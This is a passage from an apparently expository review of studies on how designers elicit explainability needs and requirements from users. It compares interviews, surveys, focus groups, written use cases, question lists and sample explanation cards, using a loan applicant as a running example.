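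One respondent did consider the drawbacks of an explanation. Asked about elaborate directions, this person answered "neutral" and commented that a driver has to take in information quickly and keep watching the road. Most people probably don't picture the moment when they would receive the explanation. Deters, Droste and Schneider, who call the same tendency confirmation bias, argue that participants don't realize that too many explanations can do harm, for example by adding to the mental effort of using the software.

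It is hard to avoid hypothetical bias and the why-not mentality at the same time. When people are asked an open question, they have to think of both the situation and the missing information, so they tend to mention too little. When a researcher describes the explanation to them, they only need to agree. In her interview with the bank, our applicant named only the factors and their weights. If the bank had instead shown her a list of six explanations, including the debts on record and their source, she might well have ticked all six. Her answers would then have included the explanation she really needed, but the bank could not have told which one it was.

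Burgath and colleagues take an approach in between. Their participants read a step-by-step description of how someone uses a piece of software and mark the steps they would need explained. Because participants aren't shown any explanations, they should be less tempted to agree with whatever is on offer, though they still have to imagine using the software themselves. Unlike a questionnaire, an interview allows follow-up questions when someone readily says yes. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compares interviews with focus groups and surveys. Another option is to require some effort from people by counting only the explanations they open while they work.

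### How long, and in what form

People might be better at saying how they want an explanation presented than what they want explained. In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people about explanations of ordinary, non-AI functions in web browsers and office programs. Participants chose one of five levels of detail, each illustrated with a sample text about inserting an image into a document. They could also pick several forms of explanation, from short text to live chat.

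Short text was the most popular format, chosen by 45 of the 57 people who answered about browsers and 38 of the 53 who answered about office software. Video tutorials came next, with 25 and 32 votes. Hardly anyone wanted interactive training or live chat. The middle level of detail was the most popular, with 23 and 29 votes, and only two people in each group chose the highest.

Participants also took a short quiz on each type of software. Their scores had almost no relation to the level of detail they chose. The correlations were −0.03 for browsers and −0.07 for office software, where 0 means no relation. Knowledge seemed to affect the form of explanation people chose only for office software, where those who knew more tended to choose simpler forms.

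The survey's design may have shaped the answers as much as the participants' own views did. People who have no strong opinion often choose the middle of a scale, and nobody taking this survey was stuck on a real task. The sample texts also differed in more than their level of detail. The shortest covered only the fact that the function inserts images, while the longest also covered colour saturation, layers and custom scripts. A participant who rejected the longest text might have been happy to read an equally long one about how to stop an image from moving around the page. Obaidi and colleagues warn that their participants never used the explanations they were judging, and suggest that future studies let people try them first.

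The participants' ratings of their own knowledge did correlate fairly closely with their quiz scores, at 0.62 for office software and 0.57 for browsers. This is consistent with the evidence that people overestimate their understanding, because people who rate themselves higher can also tend to score higher even if everyone is overconfident. The quiz also covered practical knowledge of programs that most participants used regularly, such as the difference between a browser and a search engine, and they could have looked up the answers. The correlations still suggest that people can say how experienced they are with a familiar program, so an interviewer could reasonably ask.

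### Experts struggle too

If lay people struggle only because they know little about AI, people who work on AI systems should find the question easy. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser et al., 2026) reports early results from a study with eight practitioners at Daimler Truck, a German commercial vehicle manufacturer. The researchers looked for people with experience in both AI projects and requirements engineering, the part of software development that settles what a system must do. Participants had to work out what explanations should be given by the company's Active Side Guard Assist, a safety system that detects cyclists and pedestrians beside a truck.

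The participants split into three groups and thought aloud as they worked. One group used interviews, another brainstorming, and the third task analysis, which breaks a job into steps. All three groups had difficulty putting explainability requirements into words. Participants understood "explanation" differently depending on their jobs. The brainstorming group kept returning to familiar topics such as performance, and the task analysis group could not work out where an explanation belonged in the driver's workflow.

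The vagueness caused trouble later, when the participants tried to write the requirements precisely and check them. They were unsure how to make the requirements measurable. In the final session, they often discussed whether a requirement was clearly worded rather than whether the explanation would help anyone understand the system or make a decision.

These results come from only eight people at one company, with no lay group for comparison, so they don't show whether experts do better than lay people. The practitioners also had to say what drivers would need, while lay participants are usually asked about their own experience, as when Juneja and colleagues asked people about their own searches. A driver who has had the system brake unexpectedly might find it much easier to say what was puzzling. Still, the Daimler Truck study makes it hard to blame the confusion about the word "explanation"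 on a lack of technical knowledge, because the people who write the requirements didn't agree on what an explanation is either.

### What lay people can say

Lay people can do much better when they have something specific in front of them. For *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?*, Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024) held three focus groups in the autumn of 2021 with 26 people, half students and half employees. Most rated their knowledge of AI as medium or lower. They discussed three invented apps: one gave investment advice, one identified mushrooms, and one chose music based on the user's voice and mood. Small groups spent 15 minutes on each app, looking at a screenshot and a short description. The moderators asked what the app needed to explain, under what conditions people would use it, and how they would react if it was wrong.

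The participants wanted to know how each of the three apps had reached a particular result. For the mushroom app, they also asked for a certainty score and alternative answers. They wanted to know what the music app did with recordings of their voices, which they considered very personal. For the investment app, they asked about the business model and whether someone was profiting from the advice.

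For the investment and mushroom apps, participants most often brought up who had made the app and what data it relied on. When the mushroom app displayed "I don't recommend it as an edible mushroom", one participant asked who this "I" was, since it could be a neighbour who had scanned a few pictures from an encyclopaedia or the German Society for Mushroom Research. Nobody asked who had made the music app, where a mistake would mean only a bad song.

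These demands are coherent and rise with the stakes, but they go beyond what standard explanation methods provide. A list of important factors might show that the app relied on the colour of the mushroom's cap, and a counterfactual might show that a paler cap would have changed its answer, but neither would reveal whether anyone competent had checked the training data. The people Juneja and colleagues interviewed also asked about sources, including whether a source was reputable and whether someone had paid for its position. In both studies, people seemed less interested in the mechanism than in whether they had good reason to rely on the result. Our applicant would have benefited from asking a similar question about who had told the bank about her debts.

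The wording of the questions probably helped. People can answer "What does the app need to explain?" without a theory of explanation, because the question is about something they can see. The participants drew on their experience of banks and services such as Spotify. The moderators never asked them to define transparency. Werz and colleagues think this may be why the discussions ranged so widely, and they list it as a limitation, though a designer looking for unexpected needs might see it as an advantage.

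But the apps were imaginary, so hypothetical bias applies here too. Werz and colleagues compare the problem to the privacy paradox, in which people say they care a lot about their privacy but hardly act on it when they use online services. People may likewise say they want sources but not use them, since the Copilot users Seymour and colleagues observed mostly left theirs unopened.

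## Interviews, focus groups, surveys and written scenarios compared

What people say they need explained depends partly on how they are asked. In 2025, *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* compared three common methods at a large German IT consulting company, whose employees used a web-based program for personnel management. The researchers held two focus groups of six people, interviewed 18 people, and collected 188 usable responses to an online survey. All the participants answered questions about the same program, so differences between programs can't explain the results.

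### Three methods at one company

The focus groups and interviews followed the same script. Participants described their job and how often they used the program, tried it out for three minutes, and heard a short introduction to explainability. Half of them then saw a taxonomy of explanation needs (a list of kinds of need with examples) and used it to name their own. The other half first named whatever needs came to mind, then saw the taxonomy and could add to their answers. This gives three conditions: no taxonomy, a taxonomy from the start, and a taxonomy after an open phase. In the survey, everyone began with the open phase.

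The table counts each need once per method and condition, no matter how many people named it. The hours include both the participants' and the moderator's time.

| Method | Taxonomy | People | Distinct needs | Per person | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | None | 9 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Interviews | From the start | 9 | 105 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Interviews | After an open phase | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
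| Focus group | None | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Focus group | From the start | 6 | 23 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Focus group | After an open phase | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Survey | None | 188 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Survey | After an open phase | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Interviewees named at least six times as many distinct needs per person as survey respondents did. Counting each need only once puts a large survey at a disadvantage, because later respondents are likely to repeat needs that others have already named. But even with repetitions included, interviewees named 11.4 needs each in the open phase, and survey respondents only 2.2. Part of the reason is that interviewees spent almost eleven minutes on the introduction and the open question, while respondents spent about four. An interviewer can also ask what someone means, as Taylor's librarians did.

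The survey figures are probably still too high. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it, and many gave up after the questions about the software or the introduction to explainability. The researchers then removed 89 of the 277 responses, including nonsense such as "??????" but also "I have no needs", which is a legitimate answer and may be correct. Dividing the number of needs by all 277 people who finished gives 1.2 needs per person before the taxonomy and 1.3 after it.

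A survey can better show how common a need is. Respondents named one need 17 times, and about a fifth of all their statements were repeats. The researchers treat this as redundancy, but a designer deciding which explanation to build first would want this information, and nine interviews can't provide it.

### Whose time, and which needs

The interviews without a taxonomy had the highest rate, producing 96 distinct needs in 7 hours and 34 minutes, or about 12.7 per hour. The paper's text gives the highest rate as 12.42, for the interviews that began with the taxonomy. This looks like a misreading of the results table, where the entry for the interviews without a taxonomy is "12:42", which is 12.7 written as hours and minutes.

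A company that questions its own staff pays for the participants' time, but a bank that invites loan applicants may pay mainly for the moderator's. Counting only the moderator's time reverses the order. The focus group without a taxonomy produced about 41 distinct needs per moderator hour and the interviews about 25, because six people were talking to one moderator. There was only one focus group per condition, and the people in one of them knew each other well, so other groups could easily produce different figures. An hourly rate also doesn't show whether a few people dominate a group, as Habiba and colleagues saw during brainstorming at Daimler Truck. Neither way of counting includes the work of sorting the answers, which for the survey meant 471 statements.

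The lists from the three methods overlapped very little. In the condition with a late taxonomy, 105 of the 133 interview needs came up in neither the survey nor the focus group, although the survey had 188 respondents from the same company. The researchers conclude that each method brings out different needs and that companies should combine them. But employees may have had so many possible needs that even two groups questioned in the same way by the same interviewer would name mostly different ones. The coding also affects the overlap, since finer distinctions between needs produce less of it. A single requirements engineer decided which statements expressed the same need, consulting a colleague when unsure.

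The overlap figures for the open phase are unusable because they contain an error. The diagram labels 327 needs as exclusive to the survey, 96 to the interviews and 19 to the focus group. These are the totals for each method, so they can't all be exclusive counts, because the diagram also shows 24 needs shared between the survey and the interviews.

Personnel software is also not mainly AI. In the open phase, the largest group of needs concerned domain knowledge, such as unfamiliar terms. Only a little over a fifth of the needs in the interviews and the survey concerned the system's behaviour, which is what AI explanations usually address. Another 13% to 15% fell under "feature missing", which an explanation presumably can't fix. Nobody built the explanations, so we don't know whether the people who named 133 needs would have been better served than those who named 19.

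### When to show people a taxonomy

With all three methods, people named the most needs when they saw the taxonomy after an open phase. The researchers suggest that seeing the taxonomy early narrows what people think of, and that seeing it later reminds them of needs they left out.

The interview figures seem to support this, but the rise from 10.7 to 14.8 needs per person is partly an artefact, because the later figure includes every need the same nine people had already named and so could not have fallen. A fairer comparison is between their 133 needs and the 105 from the nine people who had the taxonomy from the start. Both groups spent about 20 minutes on the introduction and on naming needs, so extra time does not explain the difference. But the interviewer asked the first group twice, and a second request might have brought out more needs even without a taxonomy. Testing this would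 have required a group that was asked a second time without seeing the taxonomy. The researchers also ran no statistical tests, and with nine people in each group, a few talkative interviewees could account for the difference.

The kinds of need that people added are better evidence that the taxonomy helped. In the open phase, none of the nine interviewees named a need about security or privacy. After seeing the taxonomy, they named three, and the group that had it from the start also named three. Among survey respondents, the number rose from one to four. These numbers are small, but personnel software handles employees' personal data, so some people had probably wondered about privacy already. They may not have thought of it as something a program could explain. But some people may have named a privacy need only because the taxonomy had a heading for it.

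Using the taxonomy elicited 37 additional distinct needs from nine interviewees and the same number from 188 survey respondents. An interviewer can go through a list with someone and wait for an answer, but a survey respondent can easily skip the list.

Whatever the numbers turn out to be, designers who want to know which needs people notice on their own have to ask the open question before showing the list. Once people have seen the list, nobody can find out what they would have said without it.

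Groen, Deters and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, describe a similar order for eliciting privacy needs: open questions, then scenarios, then a detailed analysis. They recommend separate workshops for the people whose data a system holds and for those who process the data, because the two groups may want incompatible things. The same could apply at a bank, where an applicant may want to see everything the bank knows about her, while a loan officer may want to know what he is allowed to tell her. Groen and colleagues developed this procedure in practice and do not compare it with another order.

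### Reading a scenario step by step

A written scenario can remind people what happens when they use a program, which is part of what an interviewer does. Burgath and colleagues tried this in a November 2026 study with 13 employees of Avacon Netz, a German grid operator. All had technical backgrounds, and eight were master craftsmen or state-certified technicians, so they were more used to technical documents than many lay users are.

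Participants read twelve use cases, which are tables that describe each step of a task, including what happens when something goes wrong. Six described Envilio, an electrical grid design program that the company had only recently introduced, and six described Microsoft Teams, which everyone already used daily at work. They wrote their needs next to the steps.

The participants spent 40 to 50 minutes each and named 153 needs in total, 105 for Envilio and 48 for Teams, even though the Teams use cases had more steps. That is about one need for every eight steps read for Envilio and one for every twenty for Teams. They clearly weren't asking for everything, unlike many respondents in Puglisi's survey of familiar apps. Having to write something probably discouraged idle requests, but it may have discouraged some real ones too.

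The difference between the programs is harder to interpret. Teams may need less explanation because its makers designed it for a broad public, or because the participants had already learned how it works. They may also have grown so used to it that they no longer noticed what they didn't understand. Burgath and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that people who have forgotten some steps in a familiar task will ask about them when they see them written down.

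Participants named an average of about twelve needs each without an interviewer, close to the number from the interviews at the IT company. But those twelve needs covered two programs, about eight for Envilio and four for Teams, whereas each interviewee named about twelve for a single program. Somebody also has to write the use cases, although many software projects need them anyway.

Two researchers independently sorted the written statements into a taxonomy's categories. They agreed on 76% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.72, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement. Burgath and colleagues take this agreement as an indirect sign that participants expressed their needs clearly, but it is rather weak evidence, because two coders can agree that "Why does it do that?" concerns the system's behaviour without knowing what would answer it.

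After the researchers settled their disagreements, 67 needs concerned the system's behaviour, 52 how to operate it, 23 domain knowledge, and 10 privacy or security. Only one concerned the user interface, which makes sense because a use case doesn't show the screen. More generally, readers can only question what the writer has included. A use case for our applicant's bank might include the step "The system requests the applicant's debts from a credit agency". That could lead her to ask which debts the agency has on record, a question she would be unlikely to think of in an interview. But she couldn't learn from a scenario written in advance that her own record is wrong. A step such as "The system displays a risk score" also gives no specific score, so it can't surprise a reader as an odd result would.

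Burgath and colleagues cite a usability study by Hornbæk and colleagues that gives some idea of how much written scenarios miss. Experts looked for likely usability problems in use cases, and the researchers compared the results with a test in which people thought aloud while using the software. Of all the types of problem found, 24% came up both ways, 42% only in the use cases and 34% only in the test, so the experts missed more than half of the types that the test revealed. The 42% could include problems that the test did not trigger, but also some that no user would have. The experts also felt they needed a lot of imagination to picture a system from its use cases.

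The main advantage of use cases is that they can be written before the software exists. But Burgath and colleagues based theirs on programs already in use at the company, which may have made the steps easier to picture. Hypothetical bias could therefore be stronger with a system that nobody has built. The participants also saw the taxonomy before they started reading, so the study can't show which needs people would report from use cases alone. Burgath and colleagues plan to use the method in a live development project and check whether the needs people write down arise when they use the software.

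### From a raw statement to a testable requirement

Whichever method designers use to collect people's statements, someone still has to turn them into explainability requirements that developers can build and test. To help with this, Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues' *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context* (2025) includes a sentence template with gaps for who needs the explanation, what it is about, who or what provides it, and in which context.

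They tried the sentence template on a system that uses sensors to recognise which phase a surgical operation has reached. One original requirement was that the system must catch errors and log meaningful messages about them. In the rewritten version, a surgeon wants an explanation of the error, shown on a screen in an "intuitive and understandable framework". This makes it clear whom the explanation is for, but nobody could test whether a framework is intuitive. One analyst spent just over five hours learning the approach, applying it to 14 candidate requirements and drawing some example scenarios. She found the template clear, but thought the scenarios were more useful than the template for discussions with clinicians.

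Obaidi and colleagues published a guideline in June 2026 that addresses such wording. They collected 24 possible properties of a good requirement from the literature and from interviews with three developers. Twenty practitioners then rated most of these and picked the most and least important. The final guideline has ten properties. A requirement should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, structured, objective and complete, describe only one thing, and use defined terms. Each property comes with an instruction for the writer, and the instruction for unambiguity lists "intuitive" among the words to avoid.

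In this workflow, an engineer enters a statement, such as an app review, and a language model drafts a requirement from it. The model then scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests improvements. The engineer revises the draft, by hand or with the model's help, and can check it again.

Suppose our applicant tells the bank, "I've paid everything off, so what have they got against me?", and the first draft reads "The system must clearly explain the decision and all relevant debts." The table applies four of the checks to this draft.

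| Property | Problem with the draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Describes one thing | It covers both the decision and the debts. | Write a separate requirement for the decision. |
| Defined terms | It doesn't say which debts are "relevant". | Include every debt that the system used. |
| Completeness | It doesn't say when or where the explanation appears. | Put the explanation in the notice whenever the system refuses a loan. |
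| Verifiability | No test can show that it explains the debts "clearly". | Give the amount, source and date of each debt. |

The revised requirement is "When the system refuses a loan, the refusal notice lists every debt that the system used, with its amount, source and date." A developer can build this, and a tester can compare the notice with the data. Finding out whether applicants understand the list requires a separate test with readers.

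Six practitioners tried the workflow. Each wrote three requirements by hand with the guideline and then three with the tool, which used the model GPT-4o-mini. The average time per requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds (23.5%). Because everyone wrote by hand first, practice may explain some of the gain. Eighteen developers then rated the requirements, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the handwritten and tool-assisted ones, either for how well they were written or for how much they would help with implementation. Saving 26 seconds on each of the 364 distinct needs from the survey at the IT company would total less than three hours, which is small compared with the 39 hours spent collecting them.

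An earlier attempt without the guideline went worse. In Obaidi, Droste and colleagues' *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 wrote requirements from 58 reviews of the Spotify app, and four engineers wrote their own. Eight other engineers, who didn't know which version was which, chose the human version 296 times and the model's 168 times, mostly for relevance and correctness. The researchers had told the model to begin each requirement with "The system must explain", so it could not propose changing the system instead. Language models have improved greatly since then, but even a much better one would still have only the review to work from.

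The guideline did not prevent this problem either. One of the lowest-rated requirements from the 2026 tool was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, without specifying which part was confusing. Another was for error-free quantities of juice in a shopping list, which would require fixing a fault and could not be met by an explanation.

Correctness was among the properties that practitioners most often put in their top five, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out of the guideline, reasoning that nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what people need. The bank could write "When the system refuses a loan, the refusal notice lists the five factors with the greatest weight, and each weight as a percentage." This requirement could pass all ten checks, and it is what our applicant asked for before the system launched, but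 the notice would still not show her the debt she had paid off. To discover the mistake, the bank would have to show applicants a draft notice containing their own data and ask whether anything looked wrong or was missing.

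## Lists of questions and example explanations used as prompts

People can often recognise a question they want answered even if, like our applicant with her recorded debts, they could not have thought of it themselves. Designers therefore show people ready-made questions, categories of need or sample explanations, and ask which ones matter to them. This works only if the right item is on the list, so the source of the list matters.

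### Starting from questions or from techniques

In the first experiment of *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Brian Lim and Anind Dey had participants read scenarios about four context-aware applications and say what they would want to know. Context-aware applications act on what they sense about the user's situation, like a phone that silences itself during a meeting. Users see what the application did, but not what it sensed or why it acted. Lim and Dey sorted the participants' answers into types. As Liao and colleagues list them, the types covered the application's inputs and outputs, its reasoning (how, why, why not, what if and what else), how certain it was, and how the user could control it.

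In the second experiment, Lim and Dey asked people directly which of these types of information they would want, and tested whether receiving it would satisfy them. Testing satisfaction is useful because someone can ask a question and still be unhappy with every available answer. But people could be satisfied with information about an application in a story without being helped by it.

Liao and colleagues instead built their XAI Question Bank from existing explanation techniques. They wanted to explore how designers could use these techniques, so they surveyed them and then worked out which questions each could answer. Four of Lim and Dey's question types (how, why, why not and what if) fitted the techniques directly. They drew two more from the techniques, about what would have to change for a case to get a different result and how much could change without affecting the result. They then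 added three categories for general facts about a system: its input (its training data), its output and its performance.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later suggested ways to answer each kind of question. The table shows the nine categories, each with a sample question in our applicant's words.

| Category | The applicant might ask | Suggested kind of answer |
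|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past borrowers did the system learn from? | Source, size and limitations of the training data |
| Output | What does my score mean? | What the system produces and how to use it |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known weaknesses |
| How | How does it judge people in general? | The main factors or rules |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | The factors in her case, or similar cases with the same result |
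| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | What approval would have required, or typical approved cases |
| What if | What if I asked for a smaller loan? | The result after that change |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Small changes that would reverse the result |
| How to still be this | How much could my income rise before the answer changed? | The range over which the result stays the same |

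An answer to her "why" question might mention existing debt and make her suspicious, but none of the nine categories covers whether the system's information about her is correct. The techniques take a person's data as given and explain what the model did with them, so a list based on these techniques can easily leave that question out.

Liao and colleagues discussed the list with 20 designers and user-experience researchers at IBM and did not interview end users. The participants worked on products such as decision-support tools for doctors and business analysts. Most of them first listed the questions that users of their product would ask, then went through cards showing the categories, with a blank card for anything missing.

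The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted one of the nine categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article, and condensed the remaining 24 into five new questions. Some of these concerned how the system changes over time, what its technical terms mean and what happened to other users. The test for coverage was lenient, because a question only had to fall under one of the categories. For example, a question about the size of the training sample counted as covered, although the original list only asked about other aspects of the data.

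Both the gaps and the surplus seem to reflect how the researchers made the list. Lim and Dey had included control as a type, but it is not among the nine categories. Some of the unmatched interview questions were about control, asking how users could change the system. Three of the nine categories concern hypothetical changes (what if, how to be that, and how to still be this), but the practitioners mentioned only three such questions from users.

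Users may still have wanted these explanations. Few commercial products offered them at the time, and Liao and colleagues, citing Lim and Dey, note that people may start to want a kind of explanation once they know it exists. If no one asks "what if" questions, a designer can't tell whether people don't need the answers or haven't thought to ask.

### From questions to a design

The question-driven design process has four steps: designers collect users' questions, sort them and choose the most important, match those with techniques, and then repeatedly revise and test a design. A team tried it on a system for predicting which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses first described how they judged such risks and how an AI system might help. The interviewers then asked them what they would want to know about the system, without showing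 them the Question Bank, which the team later used to sort the answers.

The participants came up with 54 questions, between three and twelve each. Their experience with AI affected how many questions they asked and how varied they were. One participant, who had worked extensively with AI systems, asked twelve. This effect of experience is a good reason to offer a list, since open questions favour people who already know what there is to ask.

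All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked what they could do to reduce the risk. The second question belongs to "how to be that", one of the categories the IBM practitioners had barely mentioned. The question makes sense for people whose job is to act on the prediction. Five asked about the training data and four about performance.

The interviewers also asked why people wanted to know and what a good answer would look like, and these follow-up questions mattered for the design. The first version listed changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk, including changes to their medical history, which nobody can make. One participant had said that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then excluded unchangeable factors, and the designers linked others to something a doctor could do. For pneumonia risk,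 they added information about a vaccine and a way to order it. Both versions answered a "how to be that" question, so the team could not have told from the category alone which one was useful.

The answers about performance fitted the questions less well. Participants wanted to know which patients the system worked worse for. The engineers doubted that a general description of its limitations would be reliable or useful, so the team chose to show how uncertain the system was about each prediction. But the practitioners in the 2020 interviews had repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users couldn't tell what to do with them. Taylor's library visitors compromised their own questions, whereas here the team changed what the participants had asked.

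Liao and colleagues also suggest using the Question Bank as a checklist when a team has little access to users, and even letting the team pick the questions that seem to apply. This may be better than not thinking about users at all, but it doesn't elicit users' needs, because the team is choosing from questions that came from other designers and from the available techniques.

### What people ask when nobody shows them the list

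*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) compared the Question Bank with what people asked while using an AI system. Twelve art historians spent about 25 minutes each with imgs.ai, a tool that searches museum collections for visually similar pictures. They thought aloud while working on a search from their own research. Nobody asked them what they wanted explained or showed them the Question Bank. Three researchers then matched the art historians' comments to the Question Bank's 49 questions and noted any needs the questions didn't cover.

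The researchers added 11 questions, leaving out any that would apply only to this tool. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | New questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | 2 | Can I upload my own pictures? What does this button do? |
| Settings | 2 | How does this setting affect the results? What would I get if I changed it? |
| Output | 4 | Which museum is this picture from? Do the results cover only certain periods? How many pictures can it show me? Why did it show me pictures before I had searched? |
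| Changes to the system | 2 | What did the last update change? Does it learn from what I do? |
| Responsibility | 1 | Who made this? |

The art historians often asked who had made the tool, as people in Werz and colleagues' focus groups wanted to know who was behind the mushroom app. Their questions about output also make sense for their work, because a researcher who doesn't know which museums a search includes can't tell whether a missing picture is rare or outside the collection. A sentence on the search page could provide this information, but a technique for explaining the model's predictions could not.

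Sipos and colleagues argue that a need counts whether or not anyone knows how to meet it, so a list should include questions about usability. This seems right, although a question about what a button does may call for a better label rather than an explanation. Similarly, someone who asks which museum owns a picture may just want to know about the picture rather than need the AI system explained.

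The researchers also spent a lot of time telling the existing questions apart. "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same comment. Words such as "instance", "parameters" and "top rules" were also unclear, so they wrote a definition and an example for every question. Lay people ticking these questions on a list would presumably find them at least as confusing. If two items mean the same thing to them, counting their ticks will also overstate how much they care about it.

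The study involved one tool and one profession, and its participants were experts in their field, so other users would probably add different questions. It still shows that people using a real system had needs that neither the survey of techniques nor the interviews with designers had identified.

A list can also start from people's complaints. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* built its taxonomy from a questionnaire in which 84 people described their experience with the three programs they had used most recently, including what had frustrated or confused them. Three researchers identified 315 explanation needs in the answers and grouped them into five categories. They included implicit needs, such as when someone remarked that some functions were not obvious.

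| Category | Share of needs | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50.5% | How do I sort e-mails into folders automatically? |
| System behaviour | 30.2% | Why can't I see the events in a shared calendar? |
| Domain knowledge | 8.6% | What does "experimental sharpening" mean? |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which of my personal data does it store? |
| User interface | 3.5% | Why did some functions move after the update? |

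Only 15 of the 315 needs (4.8%) concerned an algorithm or its results, the subject of much of the Question Bank. Much of this difference is due to the software, since most people described messaging apps, e-mail, office programs and websites rather than anything they would call AI. The question's wording also matters. The researchers asked whether anything had confused people because they expected a question about the system's behaviour to produce more needs about algorithms and their results.

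All 315 needs fitted the five categories, but this doesn't test the taxonomy, because the researchers derived the categories from those same needs. A taxonomy based on complaints also leaves out gaps people never noticed, such as our applicant's.

### Showing people sample explanations

People may find it easier to react to a sample explanation than to an abstract question about "instances" and "predictions". In 2019, Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 adults without technical knowledge of AI for a study called EUCA (End-User-Centered explainable AI), which they report on in *Invisible Users* (2023). The interviews covered four tasks: estimating the price of a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and learning to identify birds for an exam.

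Participants first said in their own words what information they would need for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether to trust the system. After a five-minute tutorial, they received cards showing different forms of explanation, such as a bar chart of important factors, a similar case, a set of rules or the system's accuracy. They chose and ranked the cards that would serve the purpose, and could alter them or draw new ones on blank cards.

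Jin and colleagues took most of the forms from existing explanation techniques and left out those that required technical knowledge. Their cards therefore have much the same origin as the Question Bank, but participants could ask for something else in the open round and with the blank cards.

For eight of the eleven purposes, participants chose, more than half the time, the card showing how much each factor counted. But it's not always clear what they thought they were choosing. Only seven people clearly understood that a "typical example" was an average member of a category, and others may have taken it for a case similar to their own. Seven found the decision tree, a branching diagram of the system's rules, hard to interpret, and two did not understand the counterfactual example. Participants had these problems even after a tutorial and a check that everyone had understood the cards. In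 an online survey, the researchers might have counted these choices without discovering the misunderstandings.

The comments were more informative than the rankings. After seeing typical examples, some participants asked for unusual ones, such as how the car would perform at night or in bad weather. Another participant, who saw a curve showing how one factor affected the result, wanted a version for people whose other details matched their own. In both cases the card was useful mainly because people could see what was wrong with it. Some of the same researchers later designed a technique that looks for unusual cases in which the system makes a serious mistake, so participants were not limited to requesting what was already available.

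Participants also asked for information that had little to do with explaining a model, such as independent reviews, official approval and who would be liable for a mistake. One person would not accept a self-driving car based on information alone and wanted to ride in one first. Some of these requests may have come from the open round, before participants saw the cards. The requests suggest that people need much more than the forms of explanation on the cards to rely on a system.

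### Wanting everything on the list

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) turned the Question Bank into a survey for 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Participants marked the questions they could already answer and the ones they were curious about. For every question, most or all participants either knew the answer or were curious about it. Taken at face value, this means people wanted to know everything about the app's AI.

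The interviewers then asked how much effort people would make to find out. Ten of the 20 would not go far out of their way, though some would read an explanation if it was easy to find. Only a few, who worked with AI or had an unusually strong interest in birds, were keen to look for answers. The survey seems to have produced the same why-not mentality as Puglisi's questions about familiar apps, and the interviewers revealed it by asking one more question, about effort. But people only said how much effort they would make, and nobody measured what they would really do.

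One participant said that questions about individual results, such as "why" and "what if", would never have occurred to them. Three others became more curious as the interview went on. A list is meant to raise questions people would not have thought of, so these responses do not show that the list created the interests. The participants' reluctance to spend time on the answers is better evidence that the need was weak.

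Participants' answers changed when the interviewers asked how they used the app. All 20 now wanted practical information that would help them work with it, such as what it was good and bad at, how certain a result was, and which part of a recording contained which bird. Two had already trimmed recordings or removed the location to see how the results changed. This amounted to asking "what if" questions, though they might not have recognised that category on a survey.

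Kim and colleagues point out that people expressed these needs before seeing any sample explanations, so the samples can't have suggested them. But the survey may have, because it included questions about performance. The interviewers later showed mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, and 14 participants said they would use them to get better at identifying birds themselves. Four of these 14 also hoped to learn how to give the app better input, such as clearer photographs. One criticised a heat map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced the result, because it gave no hint about how to take a better picture. The samples helped people say what they wanted an explanation for.

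### Do lists steer people?

The main objection to these methods is that a list steers people towards what whoever wrote it can supply. For example, a company that can calculate factor weights puts them on the list, people tick them, and the company concludes that users need them. The Question Bank is open to this objection because it started from available techniques. The Merlin survey strengthens the objection because it suggests that people will express interest in almost anything on a list.

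Two studies found questions missing from the list, but they don't establish the usual reply that people add what is missing if the list allows it. Liao and colleagues found 46 questions outside their categories, and Sipos and colleagues found 11 more. However, the practitioners in the first study named many of their questions before they saw the cards, and the art historians in the second never saw the list. The findings show that the list was incomplete, but not whether people looking at a list notice what it lacks.

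EUCA provides better support for the reply, since its participants had the cards in front of them when they asked for untypical examples. But they were building on something the cards already showed, and their other requests, such as independent reviews, are familiar from buying almost anything. A blank card helps people who have noticed a need missing from the list, but it does little for someone who doesn't know what there is to ask about. Our applicant might write that her colleague got a loan, or that the decision was unfair, but she is unlikely to mention a credit agency.

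It is hard to say how strongly these lists steer people's answers, because none of the studies gave different lists to comparable groups. Researchers could test this quite easily by giving half the participants a list based on techniques and the other half a list based on complaints, then asking both groups what they would want to know about the same decision. If each group's answers mostly repeated the list it had seen, designers would have good reason to distrust what people tick on such lists.

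Until then, designers can at least ask an open question first, since that order produced the most needs per participant in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*. They can also ask people why they picked an item and how much time they would spend on the answer, as the hospital and Merlin interviewers did.

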